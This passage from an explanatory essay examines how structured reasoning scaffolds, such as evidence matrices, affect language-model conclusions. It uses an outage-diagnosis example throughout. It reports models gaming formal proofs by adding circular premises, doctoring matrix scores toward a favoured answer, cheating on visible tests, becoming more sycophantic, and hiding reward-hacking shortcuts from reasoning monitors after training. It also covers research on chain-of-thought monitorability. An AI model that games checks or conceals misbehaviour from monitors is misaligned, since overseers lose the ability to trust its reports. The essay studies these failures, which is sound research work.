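An argument graph connects claims with arrows that mean "supports" or "attacks", and a fixed rule calculates how strong each claim is after objections. A simple rule could multiply a claim's strength by 1 minus the strength of each objection. Suppose the claim that the logins indicate an attack has a strength of 0.8, and someone objects, with a strength of 0.5, that the unknown address belongs to a contractor. The claim's strength falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If the contractor then denies having logged in and the objection's strength falls to 0, the claim's strength returns to 0.8.

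This lets a reader challenge one argument and immediately see how that affects the conclusion. Its effect on accuracy is much less clear. Korb and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of argument mapping, in which students draw such diagrams by hand. At best, a one-semester course raised critical-thinking scores by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with other courses. No conclusions were calculated from those diagrams, so the result doesn't show whether a rule for combining arguments would improve a model's conclusions.

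### Entries made to fit the answer

A fixed rule prevents a model from ignoring its entries, but the model can still choose entries that produce the answer it already favours. After the three changes that doctored the outage matrix in favour of an attack, the EMR-ACH formula still puts the faulty update ahead by 5.1 to 4.0. But if the model also lowers the update's score on the logins from −1 to −2, on the grounds that an update can't log in from anywhere, the attack wins by 5.8 to 1.3.

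The third test, which changes the evidence and reruns the whole scaffold, can check whether the model is steering the total. Scoring each cell in a separate call may make this steering harder.

The equivalent in logic is to add a convenient premise. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the models wrote the premises and the proof together, they showed no sign of systematic cheating, even with a prompt that encouraged loose translations. They usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

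Cheating appeared when the researchers split the work into two stages and told the models to keep the premises from the first stage unchanged in the second. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, most often after an honest proof had failed. In more than half of these cases, the new premise was the conclusion itself, which made the proof valid but circular. A program can easily catch added premises by comparing those from the two stages, and a developer could have it reject any proof that contains one.

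DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever added premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them in the first stage. In one problem, it wrote in its reasoning that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and then used that reading. Comparing the stages doesn't reveal these mistranslations because the premises didn't change from one stage to the next.

Kim and colleagues used another check that can sometimes catch such errors. They had the model try to prove the conclusion in one run and its opposite in another. If both proofs succeed, at least one translation is probably wrong, although in seven problems the original premises contradicted each other. The check doesn't catch a misreading that both runs share.

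### Honest mistakes in translation

Most translation errors can arise by accident, and a solver can detect some of them. If the translated statements contradict each other, or allow several answers to a question that should have one, the translation is probably wrong and the system can decline to answer. On the puzzles about family relationships, SatLM answered 76% of the questions and was right on 90% of those.

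That doesn't help when an error produces a different problem that also has a single solution, as writing 9:16 instead of 9:18 might. To catch such errors, someone who hasn't seen the answer can compare each statement with the sentence it came from. A second model can also do this, but less reliably. In one logic problem, "a design by Max" had become a design that Max adores, and the model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the error. It is safer to add test cases in which changing one fact should reverse the answer, and to confirm that it does.

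### The same evidence counted twice

Suppose the outage reports contain three alerts about the unknown logins, all from one sensor, and the model gives each alert its own row. The attack now scores highest under EMR-ACH, by 7.3 to 2.9, and ties with the faulty update under the ACH rule, even though nothing new has happened on the network.

EMR-ACH is especially exposed to this because it adds scores across articles as well as indicators, so one agency report reprinted by ten newspapers can count ten times. Aperstein and colleagues remove articles with the same web address, and for a smaller set of questions they require at least three different websites, but reprints on different sites can pass both filters. Aperstein and colleagues leave the overlap between indicators to future work.

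To check for this, the developer can label each row with its original source, keep one row per source and recalculate. If the winner changes, the result depended on counting a source more than once. A Bayesian network can handle partial overlap, but only if someone includes the common source in the network. If the initial chance of an attack is 20% and an alert is four times as likely during an attack as otherwise, two independent alerts raise the chance of an attack to 80%. If the second alert only repeats the first, the chance should be 50%.

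### Missing knowledge and overrides

A calculation leaves out whatever has no place in the structure, such as base rates in an ACH matrix. In the outage case, an engineer might remember that this supplier's updates have set off false login alerts before, but no row records that, so it doesn't affect the total. Some problems also don't translate well into formal logic.

The model or a person can list what the structure omits and add it as further entries. They should do this before seeing the total, so that the total can't influence what they add. AuditForecast's adjustments for recent developments are one example. Having the model answer the same question freely in a separate session also helps. When the free answer differs from the calculated one, a person can look for the missing factor.

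The remaining option is to let someone overrule the calculation, but then the conclusion is no longer guaranteed to follow from the structure. EMR-ACH has an optional last stage in which one agent argues for each hypothesis and a judge picks the winner. The judge's choice replaces the calculated result, so when this stage is on, the matrix may again have no effect on the conclusion.

Some overrides are right. In one of the logic problems, GPT-5 added the conclusion as a premise, completed the proof, and then reported the answer as uncertain because the premise wasn't legitimate. A developer who allows overrides can store the calculated answer first, require a written reason for departing from it, and compare the calculated and final answers once the correct ones are known. If the overrides are more accurate, the written reasons may show what the structure lacks, and the developer can disallow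 overrides if they are less accurate.

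## Designs that control what the model sees, in what order, and what it is trained for

A model can account for things that code has no rule for, such as two alerts coming from the same sensor, or a log file deserving more trust than someone's memory. A developer who wants that kind of judgment has to let the model write the conclusion, but make it hard for the model to reach one without using the structure. The developer can limit the information given to each call, fix the order of the steps, keep a record that only evidence can change, or train the model to depend on what it has written.

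### Scoring each cell separately

A model already biased toward the attack hypothesis can skew all twelve scores in the outage matrix toward that hypothesis. Isolated scoring uses a separate model call to score each cell. Each call receives only one item of evidence, one hypothesis and the scale, so it has no access to the other scores or any sign of which hypothesis is ahead. A final call receives the completed matrix, but not the reports, and writes the conclusion.

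The best evidence for isolation comes from questions rather than matrices. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* tested an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In one condition, the model divided the question into subquestions (when did each band form?) and answered them all in a single reply. In another, each subquestion went to a new session that didn't see the original question. The model then received the question again with the collected answers and made its choice. These are the results, in percent for the first two rows and percentage points for the last:

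| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one reply | Subquestions in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the gain in reliance came from the subquestion format, which accounts for 19 of the 24 points in the second row. With suggested answers, the format alone made the model easier to mislead, but using separate sessions cut the loss in accuracy by two-thirds. Separate sessions lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about 4 points, but when a wrong answer was suggested, the model was right about 73% of the time with separate sessions and about 65% with chain of thought.

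The remaining loss of 9 points probably arose when the model wrote the subquestions and when it gave its final answer, because those steps were not isolated from the suggestion. The experiment used a single model from 2023, and its successors may behave differently.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), a later test, found that splitting a question into subquestions doesn't supply facts the model lacks, but does help it answer "I don't know." That would be useful in a matrix, where "can't tell" is often the right entry. The main experiments used subquestions that people had checked. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote mostly usable subquestions of its own, but weaker models did so less reliably.

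The closest parallel for scoring itself is essay marking. A marker who likes an essay overall tends to raise its score on every quality, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 models on a scale where 0 means no halo. The average was 0.26, with models ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. When models and people scored the same traits in the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. To avoid this effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language-model judges score one criterion per call by default.

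A favoured hypothesis could bias the scores in an ACH matrix in the same way. But none of these experiments compared scoring cells separately with scoring them together, so the case for separate scoring in ACH rests on argument and analogy.

### What isolation costs

Scoring each cell in a separate call would take 12 calls for the outage matrix and 180 for the 60-item battleship exercise. Making one call per row, with the hypotheses in shuffled order, would reduce these to 4 and 60. It would also keep the comparison along the row that Heuer considered essential, since a model shown only one hypothesis can't judge whether an item separates it from the others. No one has tested whether one call per row protects the scores as well as one call per cell.

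Isolation also removes context that the model may need. In the decomposition experiment, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question, then repeated them without making progress. Roberts had a similar problem with another structured technique, for finding the assumptions behind a finished report. The report was too long for the model, so he split it into pieces. The model identified assumptions well within each piece but often missed evidence about them elsewhere in the report. In the outage case, a call that includes only one login alert gives the model no way to detect that the next row describes the same alert.

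Isolation also does not remove the beliefs a model already has. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes models that, while splitting a passage into separate claims, inserted claims from memory that contradicted the passage. If a model has learned that strange logins usually mean an attack, that belief will affect every call in which it scores a login.

Hiding the reports in the last call stops the model from going back to them and ignoring the matrix. Models can learn to work under a similar restriction. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model to answer from its written reasoning alone, with the question hidden. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, and across tasks it averaged only 3 to 4 points below a version that could still see the question. Corrupting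 the reasoning also lowered the model's confidence in its answer more than it did for that version.

But a matrix of scores contains much less information than a page of reasoning. If the model sees only numbers under neutral labels in the last call, it can do little except apply a rule, which code does more reliably. To contribute any judgment, it needs at least a written reason for each score and the source of each item. Those details let it spot duplicate evidence, but they also let it work out what happened and answer from its own beliefs.

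### Scores before answers

Roberts built an ACH tool that lists hypotheses in one call, lists evidence for and against each in a second set of calls, and scores them in a third set. The tool adds up the scores, which run from −5 to +5, and exports the results to a spreadsheet, where a person can add evidence, change scores and make the decision. He tried it on the question of who planted a backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression program.

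According to a summary of his blog post, Roberts found that ACH fails as a single prompt and needs a sequence of queries that build on earlier replies. *SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, a set of notes that draws on his work, attributes this failure to the model fixing on the first hypothesis it writes down and then scoring the evidence in its favour. The notes recommend never having a model generate options and choose among them in the same prompt.

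That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a practitioner's experience. Roberts didn't publish a comparison between his tool and a single prompt, and according to the notes, nobody has formally measured how much such a sequence reduces bias. Two models gave different probabilities depending on whether they judged the evidence or the hypotheses first, so order can matter, but this doesn't show that scoring first leads to better conclusions.

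Roberts's sequence also differs from Heuer's in a way that could reintroduce bias. Heuer's analyst scores a single list of evidence, but Roberts's tool has the model produce evidence for one hypothesis at a time, so "attack" and "faulty update" may get different lists. A hypothesis could then win because the model produced more evidence for it.

Putting the scores before the conclusion in the output doesn't help if the model has already chosen an answer in its chain of thought. Separate calls enforce the order only if the early calls lack the information needed to reach a conclusion.

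### Fixing the rule in advance

A developer can also decide how scores lead to a conclusion before the model produces any. The diagnostic agent in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) fills in an evidence matrix and keeps a hypothesis only if the support for it exceeds the opposition and the key evidence supports it. The paper derives a limit on the chance of a mistake. In the most favourable case, where every item separates right hypotheses from wrong ones, the limit shrinks in proportion to

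exp(−2(½ − ε)² n)

where n is the number of items and ε is the error rate of the cells. With 20 items and an error rate of 20%, this factor is about 0.03. With an error rate of 40%, it is 0.67, which offers almost no protection.

The paper doesn't estimate ε, because no one has established the correct entry for each cell. Its audit checked whether agents followed the protocol, and an agent could follow it perfectly while entering wrong scores. Limits of this kind also normally require independent errors. If a favoured hypothesis biases every cell in the same direction, adding rows doesn't cancel the errors, so a fixed rule works better with some form of isolation.

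Rules in ordinary language leave more room for interpretation. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) gives its judging step a confidence scale on which 0.9 or more means strong evidence with no red flags, and 0.7 to 0.9 means reasonable evidence with minor concerns. The model should mark a hypothesis as supported when the evidence matches it and the alternatives are weaker. A model that already favours an attack can easily decide that the alternatives are weaker. The model must also check sample sizes and reported numbers against the code's output, and a prior opinion has much less influence on that check.

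Fixing the rule in advance requires no extra calls and stops anyone from picking a rule to suit the result. The case for it rests on logic, and none of these papers measured how much it changes a model's conclusions.

### A record that only evidence can change

The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied seldom revised a belief when the evidence contradicted it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), which is designed to make such revisions explicit. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was sound and the result valid. Without that certification, the software records the evidence but leaves the probability unchanged.

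The software also lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. One hypothesis, for example, started at 0.35, fell to 0.16 after a piece of evidence and ended as refuted. The agent can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further, with a reason. Nobody can delete an entry from the log.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried HEP on three questions in materials science, each about which crystal structures a particular simulation model favors for a family of compounds, and why. On one question, they compared HEP with an agent that plans, acts and replans. Both used the same base model (GPT-5.5) and computational tools, and each ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With HEP, the next step after evidence was a belief update 78% of the time.

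Part of that contrast comes from how belief updates were counted. Attaching evidence in HEP automatically counts as one if the probability changes, while the planning agent had no such tool and would have had to state a revision in its text. The comparison shows that HEP makes an agent record its revisions, but not whether the planning agent's conclusions responded less to the evidence or which agent was right more often.

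Some of the agent's beliefs changed a lot. It gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough.

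The thresholds are also easier to meet than they appear. The agent could merge several hypotheses into a new one, and merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average. A typical merged hypothesis therefore met the requirement for support before the agent had attached any evidence to it, although the hypotheses it combined had to have some.

HEP controls when a belief may change, but the agent decides by how much, which evidence to attach and whether that evidence is valid. In the outage case, an agent could propose "attack" at 0.75, attach the unknown logins, raise the probability to 0.85 and declare the hypothesis supported. The rules wouldn't require it to attach the finding that only updated machines failed. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes a design that addresses this problem by evaluating each new hypothesis against all the evidence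 collected so far. Takahara and Mizoguchi themselves suggest replacing the agent's certification with automatic checks or an independent auditor.

The protocol also depends on a capable model. GPT-5.5 either reached a verdict on each hypothesis or shelved it, while GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% open. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 did its calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

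### Rewards that decoration can earn

Developers can also train the model to use a structure. In reinforcement learning, the simplest way is to reward outputs that contain it. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for an explanation section followed by an answer section, which a program detects by pattern matching. A model gets the format point even if its answer is wrong, and it can get all 3 points with an explanation that had nothing to do with its answer. AgentCDM's reward for following the ACH protocol has the same weakness.

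Rewarding only correct answers doesn't ensure that a model relies on its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure reliance, they cut the model's reasoning short at many points and averaged how much this changed the probability it gave its final answer, compared with the full reasoning. Reliance fell on 19 of the 40. On puzzles where the reasoning ended up both unused and uninformative, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) likewise cites a finding that this kind of training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

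One remedy is to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. On eight tasks where reliance was close to zero, showing the model 64 worked solutions from a stronger model raised the reliance score at the end of training from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also raised the score without examples by adding it to the reward, and accuracy stayed about the same.

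### Training the answer to follow the reasoning

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, penalise a model for keeping its answer after someone breaks its reasoning. During training, a program makes a small change to the written reasoning, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus, and compares the model's answer probabilities before and after:

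total loss = task loss − λ × divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities

Training reduces the loss, so it rewards the model for a large divergence, with λ setting the weight of that reward. On grade-school mathematics, the share of correct answers that changed after such an edit rose from 22.4% to 85.1%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. Training took about 9% more computation. A model could game a fixed set of edits by learning to react to particular symbols, so the team trained a second model to make varied edits. On kinds of edit absent from training, between 64% and 76% of correct answers changed.

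In one example, the reasoning contained 20 − 8 = 12, and the edit changed the minus to a plus. The ordinary model still answered 12, but the specially trained one answered 28. The trained model relied on the edited reasoning and so gave a wrong answer. The ordinary model may have corrected the error, and this training penalises that too.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models learn to exploit such rewards. When a small Gemma model was rewarded for changing its answer after a cut in its reasoning, the reasoning shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 350 or fewer and usually no longer derived the answer. The model then had to guess, and guesses change easily. When the reward was based on inserted mistakes, the share of responses in which the model corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%. The cut-based reward had preserved accuracy for Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, but here it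 lowered accuracy from 41.8% to 34.2% on unfamiliar puzzles. Accuracy fell by only 2 points on the puzzles used in training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Their alternative leaves the content alone and shuffles the order of the steps:

reliance score = log probability of the answer with the original order − average log probability with shuffled orders

Accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles rose to 46.8%. When a hint changed the model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 34% of the time, compared with 19% after training on correct answers alone. But the model also became more sycophantic (22% compared with 14%), and its refusal rate was about 4 points lower on each of three tests of whether it declines questions it shouldn't answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that depends more on its reasoning is also more easily influenced by whatever gets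 into that reasoning.

This method would be wrong for an evidence matrix. Row order does not affect an ACH total, so a model that changed its conclusion after a shuffle would be mistaken. A suitable reward would use edits with known consequences, such as reversing E3 or making the harmless change to E4, but none of these training experiments used a matrix.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, kept the same reward but changed how the model learns from it. In one version, only the reasoning text, not the question or answer, directly shapes each update to the model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on mathematics was as accurate as one trained normally, and in later tests the two followed wrong hints about equally often. But when the specially trained model followed a hint, its reasoning included the hinted value about 90% of the time, while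 such mentions became less common under normal training. In a programming task, models still cheated by memorising the answers to visible tests, but most versions of the new training made them disclose this far more often.

Training can also target the link between evidence and answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. Accuracy at detecting the influence of planted cues improved by 35 points, but predictions for ordinary changes to the question improved by only 2. Changing a fact about an outage is closer to an ordinary change than to a planted cue, so the smaller figure is more relevant to a scaffold. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier attempts to improve faithfulness that also brought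 marginal gains and didn't carry over between benchmarks.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate call for each cell | One favoured answer shading all the scores | Beliefs the model brings to every call | 12 scoring calls for the outage matrix; about 4 points of accuracy in the question experiment | One 2023 experiment on questions; argument for matrices |
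| Last call sees only the structure | Returning to the reports to bypass the scores | Guessing from the names of the hypotheses | One call; 3 to 4 points of accuracy in a trained version | Viteri and colleagues, on written reasoning |
| Scores before answers | Fitting scores to an answer already on the page | An answer formed in earlier reasoning | Several calls instead of one | Roberts's experience, without a comparison |
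| Rule fixed in advance | Choosing a rule to suit the result | Biased scores and vague wording | No extra calls | Argument |
| HEP | Changing a belief without citing evidence | Selective evidence and self-certification | Tool calls for every hypothesis and item; effect on accuracy unknown | Three runs of each agent, compared on behaviour |
| Training for reliance | Ignoring the written reasoning | Following reasoning that is wrong | Retraining; from 8 points less accuracy to 5 points more | Several experiments, mostly on small models and none on matrices |

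A developer who rents a model from another company usually can't retrain it, but can use all the other designs. The cheapest designs to start with are fixing the rule and leaving the reports out of the last call. Isolated scoring is worth the extra calls mainly when something in the case, such as a manager's stated suspicion, is likely to bias the scores towards one answer.

Training a model to rely on its matrix makes the quality of the cells more important, because the model will also follow a matrix that an early suspicion has distorted. The increase in sycophancy that Yu, Chen and colleagues measured may be an example of the same effect. Such training therefore needs to be combined with isolated scoring or some other protection for the cells.

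A fairly simple experiment could fill the largest gap in the evidence. An experimenter could run a set of cases like the outage in four ways: with the whole matrix in one reply, in stages, with one call per row, and with one call per cell. Half the runs would include a note that management suspects an attack. If isolation works as its supporters expect, the note should shift the scores least when each cell has its own call. The runs without the note would show how much isolation reduces accuracy.

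## What a structure is worth to a reader when the conclusion does not depend on it

Suppose a model attributes the outage to the faulty update and would have done so whatever the outage matrix contained. A network engineer may still learn something from the matrix. She might notice that no column covers an expired security certificate, or recognise the unknown address in E2 as a contractor's. She might check E3 against the logs and find that a machine without the update failed too. None of this depends on how the model reached its conclusion.

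Defenders of the analysts' techniques make much the same case for transparency. That case is strongest where checking the steps is enough to establish the conclusion. A mathematician may guess a theorem and find the proof later, but anyone who verifies the proof knows the theorem is true. A matrix offers less assurance. Even if every score in it is right, the model may have left out evidence that favours another cause, and checking the scores won't reveal the omission.

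### Informative without being faithful

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines whether unfaithful reasoning can still show what a model did. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. One clue was a fake note from a software project, which gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

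The reasoning was often unfaithful by a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. METR also applied a relaxed standard, which accepts reasoning that shows every major step even if it misstates where the information came from. In an invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. A reader can follow the arithmetic even though the dream is false. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without writing something down, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

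METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It still detected about 99% of uses when the clue was so simple that the first model didn't need written reasoning to understand it. That result matters most for decorative structure, because the first model could have done without the reasoning it wrote.

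These figures may not apply to an evidence matrix. METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more. People reviewed only the runs that an AI judge had marked unfaithful, so the three don't include any that the judge missed. And a model that hasn't solved a hard problem has no full derivation to show, which probably made detection easier, whereas a matrix doctored to favour an attack has no such gap.

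Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones when its target is rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers came from a clue, METR's detector would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 38, so only about one alarm in five would be real. This is tolerable if someone reads every flagged case.

### How much reasoning text reveals

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed two measures that suit a reviewer's needs. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The team had a language model score the reasoning of several leading models on difficult benchmarks, and the models did well on both measures.

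Neither measure tests reliance. The doctored outage matrix would score well on both, because it is easy to read and contains everything needed to reach "attack".

OpenAI researchers measured whether a monitor (usually another model) can detect particular behaviour from the text. The score in *Monitoring monitorability*, published in December 2025, is:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

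A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags by coin toss scores 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962 ≈ 0.96, though it was measured on different tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

Measurements from late 2026 are less encouraging. According to OpenAI's documentation for its model Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that can make models' reasoning less revealing: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what they write in their reasoning. Better base models and some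 architecture changes improve the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for what a monitor could detect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its tests of unreleased models.

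So METR's results, from models of 2025, may be too optimistic about current ones.

### Google's training accident

Training can also make reasoning less informative by rewarding the model for how the reasoning looks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

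The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of the penalty on the reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less.

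The 61% is a count of words, and it can give a false idea of how many shortcuts went unmentioned. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

The behaviour got worse, but a reviewer who read the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, and someone who only searched for telltale words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

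The damage isn't inevitable. OpenAI also accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models, and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Some lost information may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that rewarding models for reasoning that was informative about their own output helped in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

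The same thing could happen to an evidence matrix. If a developer penalises a model whenever its matrix contains evidence against its conclusion, the model can avoid the penalty by changing the conclusion or by leaving out the evidence. Leaving out the evidence is easier, and it removes what a reviewer would want to see. Nobody has measured this with matrices, but the risk is a good reason to keep reviewers' opinions of a matrix out of the training reward.

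### What visible reasoning does to readers

An informative structure can still mislead people if it makes every conclusion look well founded. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

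The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the full reasoning of the model that produced it, DeepSeek R1, or a summary of that reasoning. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards, either arguing that the answer was right or giving arguments on both sides. These are the results, in percent:

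| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Said it helped them see how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 83.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

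Palod and colleagues found that showing people the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, but not of wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation raised both, and its 4-point effect on wrong answers could easily be chance, since each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments and the difference between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct is stronger than these figures support.

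The last column is more worrying. DeepSeek V3 wrote its explanations after R1 had answered, so they can't have influenced the answers. Yet people found the one-sided explanation the most helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer, well ahead of the reasoning R1 had actually written. Readers evidently can't be relied on to recognise when an explanation played no part in producing the answer.

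But the conclusion didn't depend on the two-sided explanation either, and readers who saw it accepted wrong answers least often. The difference is again within the margin of error, but it is the most direct support for the idea that a structure can help a reader without having produced the conclusion. It also suggests showing readers structures that include the evidence against the conclusion. An honest evidence matrix does this, much like a two-sided explanation, while a doctored one makes a one-sided case for an attack.

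Other experiments also found that the content matters. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites a finding that citations can increase trust even when the support behind them is weak.

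In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. But if most of the explanations pointed to the right answer, people could have improved just by following them. To show whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, an experiment needs a good share of wrong answers, as Palod and colleagues had.

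Making people warier doesn't necessarily change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that connects each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model and their confidence did not change significantly. Time pressure may partly explain this, since several participants did little editing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also mentions designs that force people to think before accepting advice, which may reduce overreliance but require more effort. For the outage, a reviewer could score the two most diagnostic rows before seeing the model's scores or conclusion.

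### Checklist or reason

Developers can present the same matrix as a checklist for review or as the reason for the conclusion. A checklist gives a person things to verify, and its value depends on whether the entries are accurate and complete. Presenting the matrix as the reason implies that the model relied on the entries, and establishing that requires a test or a suitable design.

Researchers often make the stronger claim without such support. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

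An incident report on the outage should disclose different things depending on how it presents the matrix:

| | Matrix as a checklist | Matrix as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the model filled it in | Whether the model had already given an answer | The same, and any hint about the desired answer in its input |
| Link to the conclusion | That nobody has shown the conclusion depends on the matrix | The aggregation rule, when the team chose it, and what happened when they edited the scores |
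| Evidence | The source of each row, and known gaps in the search | The same, and what happened when they changed the evidence and ran the scaffold again |
| Human involvement | Which cells a person checked, and the errors they found | The same, and any override, with the calculated result and the reason for departing from it |
| Model | Name and version | The same, and whether the tests used that version |

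For the checklist, a few sentences are enough: "A language model named the cause and then filled in this table. We have not tested whether its answer depends on the table. An engineer checked E2 and E3 against the logs." The other column requires experiments unless code calculated the conclusion. Even then, the team has to rerun the scaffold with changed evidence to check whether the scores were doctored.

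Many matrices will fall in between, like the one in the hypothetical test where reversing E3 had only about a quarter of its full effect. A team with that result should present the matrix as a checklist and publish that fraction, which is more useful to a reader than an assurance that the model "considered" the evidence.

The company that trained the model has some of the information a reader needs, including whether training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. In the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from several laboratories asked developers to report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. During the dispute over Astra, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the paper. A team that rents its model can ask the supplier for this information and state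 in the incident report if it got no answer.
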